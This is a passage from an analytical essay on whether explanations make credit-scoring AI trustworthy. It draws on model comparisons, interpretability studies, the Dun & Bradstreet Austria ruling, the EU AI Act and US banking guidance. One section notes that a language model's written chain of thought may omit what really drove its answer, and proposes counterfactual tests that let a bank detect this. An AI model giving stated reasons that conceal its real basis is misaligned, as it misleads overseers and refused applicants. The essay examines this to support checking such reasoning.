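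The usual reply is that black boxes predict better, as Paka suggested when he added "potentially less accurate" to Brainard's account. The credit study seems to support him. Its logistic regression scored 0.820 and XGBoost 0.871 on AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who repaid. XGBoost got about 13 percent of such pairs wrong, against 18 percent for the logistic regression. That difference could be worth a great deal of money to a large lender.

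But the comparison was uneven because the logistic regression had 44 inputs and XGBoost had 652. The companies also submitted six models of their own, one of which used only 20 inputs and a method designed to be easier to interpret. The study doesn't report that model's score, but the lowest score among the six was 0.844, so the model closed almost half the gap or more.

Fairer comparisons show smaller differences in performance between interpretable models and ensembles of trees. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) tested interpretable models against tuned ensembles on 24 real and 16 synthetic datasets. Krishnamoorthy's own compact models came within 1.4 points of the ensembles' average AUC, on a 100-point scale, compared with a gap of 5.1 points in the credit study. The explainable boosting machine did slightly better than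 the compact models. It adds up a separate curve for each input and a limited number of terms for pairs of inputs, so anyone can see exactly what each contributed. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that an explainable boosting machine with four chosen interactions ranked ahead of XGBoost on average across a collection of regression problems, which involve predicting a quantity instead of a yes or no.

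These averages do not guarantee a small gap on any one bank's data, and models limited to pairs of inputs can miss patterns that involve three or more. Biecek and Samek also object to dividing models into interpretable models and black boxes, because a linear model or a tree with hundreds of inputs can be too complex for a person to understand. They put the threshold as low as ten parameters. Krishnamoorthy's compact models partly answer this objection, since they have roughly 14 to 28 times fewer components than the tree ensembles.

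For tables of loan data, then, a bank should try a good interpretable model before assuming that it needs a black box. Paka's demand for reasons still stands, and may even be stronger, because an interpretable model gives exact reasons. But the case for buying software to produce reasons afterwards is weaker. Images and text are different because deep learning has brought large gains in accuracy there, as Rudin accepts for images.

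### Can anyone use the explanation?

Blattner and colleagues asked six companies how each of the 3,000 refused applicants could get approved within a year. They told the companies which inputs could change and how much people's records usually change in that time. For the complex models, the proposed changes were often too small to reverse the refusal. Reversing it required either many changes at once or much larger changes than people normally manage. When a model has hundreds of inputs, each one has little effect by itself, so four accurate reasons for a refusal can still be poor advice on how to get approved.

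The team also tested whether the tools could help lenders reduce discrimination. Some tools correctly identified inputs that accounted for much of the gap between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. But when the team followed companies' recommendations and dropped a few of the inputs that contributed most, fairness did not improve significantly and the predictions became significantly less accurate. Automated searches that built fairness into the training did better. Identifying the inputs behind the gap was therefore not enough to fix it, which is consistent with Brainard's second caution.

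The tools were more useful for monitoring. When the team applied the models to data from another period, some tools could explain a significant part of the change in the models' predictions and performance. This supports Paka's later view of explanation as a way to diagnose a model whose behavior has changed.

None of these tests gave an explanation to someone who had to make a decision. Suppose a loan officer sees that a model puts an applicant's risk at 31 percent, with a bar showing how much each input contributed. The explanation improves her understanding of the model if she can now better predict its output for the next applicant, her trust if she feels more confident in it, and her decisions if more of the people she approves repay their loans. It could improve any one of these without the others. A persuasive explanation of a bad prediction, for example, would raise her trust while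 making her decision worse.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, similarly distinguish trust, which they define as psychological confidence, from reliance, which rests on consistent results and does not require understanding. They cite a review by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, which found that most gave shallow explanations. The least used kind, in which the system adapts through interaction with the user, helped users most. By that standard, Paka's sliders are better than a fixed list of reasons.

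Jessica Hullman writes in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark* that studies of whether explanations improve people's performance at a task often find that the explanations "don't help much". Many other studies measure only whether people understand an explanation or find it intuitive. Paka's evidence for Fiddler's loan screen concerned only how intuitive it was.

Hullman, Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun give a reason to expect small effects. Software computes an attribution from the applicant's inputs and the model's prediction. An ideal decision-maker who already had those inputs and knew how they related to repayment would learn nothing about the applicant from the bars. Real loan officers can overlook something in the file, and the bars can help by drawing their attention to it. An officer might see that one missed payment accounts for most of the risk, and remember that the bank's own computer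 failed that week.

So an explanation helps when the person knows something the model doesn't and the explanation prompts them to use it. Hullman proposes checking for this before running an experiment. Researchers would first estimate how much, at best, the details of each case could improve decisions, and then how much they could add to the judgments people already make. If either figure is small, even a perfect explanation cannot do much, and a disappointing trial is weak evidence against the method. Researchers would then randomly give some people the explanation and compare their results with those of people who saw only the file and the prediction. Hullman also notes that telling users how likely a prediction is to be correct gives them information directly, though researchers often leave this out of explainable AI.

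Developers may be better placed than loan officers to use attributions. Biecek and Samek argue that even SHAP and LIME are hard to understand without technical training, and that researchers should design more explanations for the people who build and test models. A developer who sees a surprising attribution can rerun the model, look at the training data and change the model, whereas a loan officer can usually only accept or overrule the prediction.

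### Language models that write out their reasons

In their 2024 post, Paka and He attributed the difficulty of explaining language models to the size of their training datasets. Dataset size is at most part of the reason, since a logistic regression remains readable however many records it is trained on. The larger obstacle is the number of internal steps between a model's input and its output. Paka and He also suggested that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, could supply "reasoning" for models in use.

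Unlike a Shapley value, which a separate program computes after the prediction, chain-of-thought text can help produce the answer. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece can depend on everything already written, including the reasoning. But the model can also use information in the prompt that it never mentions, and the written steps may be a plausible story about an answer that had other causes.

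A bank could check this with the same kind of test that Blattner and colleagues used. Suppose a language model's written assessment of a loan file recommends refusal because of a missed payment. The bank can delete the missed payment and run the model again, several times if its answers vary. If the recommendation stays the same, the stated reason was at least not decisive. The bank can then restore the payment and change only the applicant's name. If that changes the recommendation while the written reasoning is still about payments, the reasoning has left out something that mattered. The bank could not detect either problem just by reading the assessment.

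Paka and He also said that hallucination scores provide "faithfulness, and groundedness context". In language model monitoring, these words usually refer to whether an answer agrees with the documents the model was given. In research on explanations, faithfulness means that the explanation matches what the model computed. A summary of a loan file can be faithful in the first sense and reveal nothing about why the model recommended refusal. The scores are useful for catching invented facts, but they do not fill the gap that Paka and He had just admitted.

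In a 2026 paper that covers language models, Afroogh and colleagues list chain-of-thought alongside superficial and pseudo-scientific accounts as things people loosely call explanations. They would rather have qualified experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results. For a bank, that would mean testing the system's recommendations on past applicants whose repayment record it already knows, and testing the written reasons too.

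## Evidence from banks, companies and regulators

### The AI validator

In his November 2020 banking post for Fiddler AI, Paka gave the job of running these tests to someone at the bank he called the AI validator. He explained that banks already put their statistical models through "three lines of defense". A business team builds and owns the model, a risk management team checks that it meets the bank's risk goals, and internal auditors check that the other two teams are doing their jobs. The validator would join the risk management team and know enough data science "to be able to break the model quickly".

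Before approving a credit model, the validator should be able to answer four questions:

1. Which inputs mattered most to approvals and rejections, overall or within a group?
2. Which inputs were responsible for one applicant's result?
3. Does anything about an applicant stand out from the rest of her group?
4. What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision?

Attribution helps with the first two questions, and running the model on altered inputs answers the fourth. The third may need only a comparison of files, with no explanation method. Paka's four questions are about the reasons for the model's outputs, and none covers whether the people it rates as risky go on to default, so a validator could answer them all about a model that predicts badly. Paka did, however, expect validators to attack the model with awkward inputs and to monitor it after launch.

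Paka wrote that leading banks had begun to assemble such teams, but he didn't name any. The validator he described used new tools, but the job already existed. In 2011 two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The regulators asked banks to have each model checked by skilled people who had no stake in whether it was approved.

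In *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) draw on more than a decade's experience of managing model risk to describe a model validator's job. Zhang works at Wells Fargo and Sudjianto at the software company H2O.ai. The validator first checks the data for missing incomes and impossible credit scores, then reviews the model's inputs. Sudjianto and Zhang prefer inputs that people can interpret, such as the debt-to-income ratio, and inputs that push the prediction in only one direction, so that a higher income never counts against an applicant. They argue that good inputs reduce the need for a complex model. The validator then compares predictions with outcomes, tests whether small errors in the data disrupt the model, and watches for drift.

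Sudjianto and Zhang treat explainability as important, but they get much of it by building a readable model, which is closer to Rudin's advice than to Paka's. They describe good practice but did not survey banks, so their paper doesn't show how many banks work this way.

### Who uses the explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* is the best-known study of how companies used explanations. Researchers at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, interviewed practitioners for the study and presented it in January 2020, the same year as Paka's post. According to the Partnership's *Explainable AI in Practice Falls Short of Transparency Goals*, engineers mostly used explanations to find and correct errors in their own models, and the people the models were used to assess seldom benefited. The researchers advised companies to decide who an explanation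 was for, and what that person needed to know, before choosing a method.

The interviews are almost seven years old and are based on practitioners' own accounts, not on observation of their work. But the later FinRegLab study is consistent with them, since its tools were better at diagnosing a changed model than at advising refused applicants. A more recent Austrian court case shows what one company actually told a customer.

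### The €10 phone contract

The customer, identified in court papers as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had assessed her, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was good.

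An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told CK enough. The agency had argued that the rest was a trade secret. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had complied, although the agency had told her nothing further. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The case shows how a company can give a customer an explanation that fits a different decision from the one she is complaining about, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

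The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In the September 2019 article for Fiddler AI, Paka asked whether this meant handing over the algorithm or source code. He thought it made more sense to tell people which inputs the company used and how they influenced the output.

Paka was largely right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation". It held that a company cannot satisfy this right with a formula alone or with a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain its model even if the model is complex. If it claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

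Paka was too lenient in suggesting that a lender could provide only "general parameters of the algorithm or model", because a customer could not learn from them which of her data the company used and how. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of the judgment, states that the customer must be able to understand both.

The judges also suggested that a company might meet its duty by telling the customer how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, so Paka's sliders come closer to it than his bars, which show feature attributions.

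The company must also describe the procedure it "actually applied", which is a hard standard for post-hoc explanations to meet. If an explanation includes an input that the model did not use, it describes a procedure that the company never followed.

The right covers only decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect someone. The judges' reason for it was that people cannot contest a decision, or give their side of it, without understanding why the company made it. That has little to do with trust, so the ruling supports Paka's claim that customers need reasons but not his further claim that trust in the model depends on them.

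### The EU's AI Act

Paka's July 2021 post for Fiddler AI had "EU Mandates Explainability" in its title, though the post made clear that the law was only a proposal. Paka quoted the principle that "users should be able to understand and control" how a system produces its outputs, then discussed what a refused loan applicant should learn. But the "user" in the proposal was the organisation running the system, in this case the bank, not the applicant.

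Article 13 of the final AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. The article requires a system to be usable by a deployer such as a bank, but it does not prescribe a method of explanation or require every prediction to be explained.

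Paka read a right to an explanation into the 2021 proposal, which did not contain one. Article 86, added later, is closer to what he described. It lets someone harmed by a significant decision that relied on a high-risk system ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU notes in *EU AI Act Article 86* that this right applies even when a person made the final decision, whereas the GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions.

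The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed Article 13 of the AI Act from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a first group of high-risk systems. The law firm Cobalt lists creditworthiness assessment among them. The Omnibus did not change the date for the chapter containing Article 86, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the day the Act became generally applicable.

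A refused applicant has formally had her Article 86 right since August, but it may be of little use yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The European Union also exempted private companies' high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore launch a credit model in November 2027 and stay outside most of the Act as long as it did not significantly change the design. For now, the GDPR gives the applicant a firmer claim, provided that no human meaningfully took part in the decision.

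### What American regulators ask for

On the podcast *Model Performance Monitoring and Why You Need it Yesterday*, Paka said that SR 11-7 "mandates that you need to have explainability for models after deployment". SR 11-7 did not mandate this; it was guidance, not a law, and the word "explainability" does not appear in it. The regulators asked banks for evidence that a model's design was sound, for monitoring after launch, and for comparisons of its predictions with actual outcomes. They wrote that the purpose of these comparisons "is to test the model, not individual forecast values."

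Paka could cite other passages, in which the Federal Reserve and OCC asked for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates. They also recommended changing several inputs at once to look for unexpected interactions. A bank with several hundred decision trees might well want Fiddler's tools for that. "You need explainability" was reasonable advice on how to satisfy a bank examiner.

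But the same regulators accepted models whose code banks could not inspect. They wrote that when a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and benchmarking (comparing the model with another one). Sensitivity analysis is a modest kind of explanation, so trust in these models still rests partly on explanation, though on much less than a reason for each decision.

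Paka's banking post also claimed that the regulators required banks to validate every model before launch. But the regulators allowed exceptions when a bank had too little data to do so, if it recorded the gap and used other controls to limit the risk.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It replaced the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7) and is milder in several ways. The agencies expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They no longer ask banks to review each model at least once a year. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, with extra attention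 to the model's limitations.

Unlike SR 11-7, SR 26-2 mentions "interpretability measures". It lists them as one way to judge a model's soundness when its theory is hard to check, but a bank can choose benchmarking instead. Paka had named SR 11-7 as an example of the regulation that drives demand for explainability, and that pressure has now eased for American banks.

### Reasons for refusing credit

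American credit law gives Paka much better support, because it makes explanation a precondition for one use of AI, refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This duty applies whether the lender uses a scorecard or a black-box model, so a lender that cannot find out why its model refused an applicant cannot lawfully use the model to refuse people.

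The 2026 changes did not alter the duty. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the new guidance, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models. But withdrawing guidance does not repeal an act of Congress, and according to the Federal Reserve text, regulators can still act against violations of the law.

The law requires less explanation than Paka called for. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long allowed a lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can cite "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. The lender also does not have to tell the applicant what would have changed the result.

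The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of picking the reasons from a credit-scoring system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either people who only just passed or the average of all applicants. Under the commentary, the lender may use either baseline.

### Trusting a model for its results

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes the idea that trust requires explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Medicine's theories about how treatments work have often been wrong, so he prefers to rely on careful tests of whether a treatment helps. He thinks a diagnostic program that has passed such tests deserves more confidence than a less accurate one that doctors can understand.

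A bank could likewise reason that if a model's predictions have held up on thousands of loans, a chart of its inputs adds little to the case for believing the next one, and that a plausible explanation can't make up for a poor record.

Loan models are harder to test than drugs, though, because the results come late. If a bank counts defaults over two years, a model launched in January 2027 will have its first full results in January 2029, after two years of further decisions. The Federal Reserve and OCC recognised this problem in 2011 and recommended "early warning" measures soon after launch, in addition to the full comparison. A bank might count missed first payments, for example. An explanation is available on the first day and might show that the model relies on an input that makes no sense.

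A bank also sees repayment results only for the people it approves, so it never finds out whether those it refused would have repaid. Suppose its model is far too harsh on anyone with a single missed payment. Those applicants get no loans, so they have no chance to show that the model is wrong, and its record among approved borrowers may still look excellent. The bank could test the model by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though it would lose money if the model was right. If an explanation showed that one missed payment decides most refusals, the bank would know to run the test on those applicants.

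The regulators also warned in 2011 that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times. Five years of accurate predictions while jobs are plentiful are weak evidence that a model will predict well in a recession, when the people who default and their reasons for defaulting are different. London's argument is therefore strongest when a model is tested under conditions similar to those in which it will be used.

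This evidence supports the weak reading of Paka's claim, that explanation is a useful supplement to outcome data, but not the strong reading, that trust requires explanation. Customers often report fraudulent card charges within weeks, so a bank can quickly check a black-box fraud model and has good reason to trust one that keeps passing. In lending, though, even a model with a perfect record would not give the woman who was refused credit a reason she could use or dispute.

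### From explaining predictions to controlling agents

Fiddler's own products have moved in London's direction, from explaining individual predictions to monitoring models and then to controlling AI agents. This is only weak evidence about whether Paka's argument was right, because companies build what customers will buy, and customers in 2026 were buying agents. Fiddler still sells attributions, and agents don't reduce a refused borrower's need for reasons. Language models are also much harder to explain than credit models, as Paka admitted in 2024, so the company had little choice if it wanted to serve this market. But on the strong reading of his claim, customers should not trust such systems until somebody can explain them, whereas Fiddler offers to help customers run them safely in the meantime.

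The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote in 2011 that even rigorous validation cannot eliminate model risk, and recommended limits on how a bank uses its models. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, however, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to work out suitable controls through its own risk management.

Control can replace explanation for some purposes. A bank might require a loan officer to approve every refusal letter before its AI agent sends it. The rule works even if nobody knows why the agent drafted the letter, and it gives the officer a chance to catch a mistake. But the letter has to state the reasons for the refusal or offer to supply them, so someone still has to find out why the model scored the applicant as it did.
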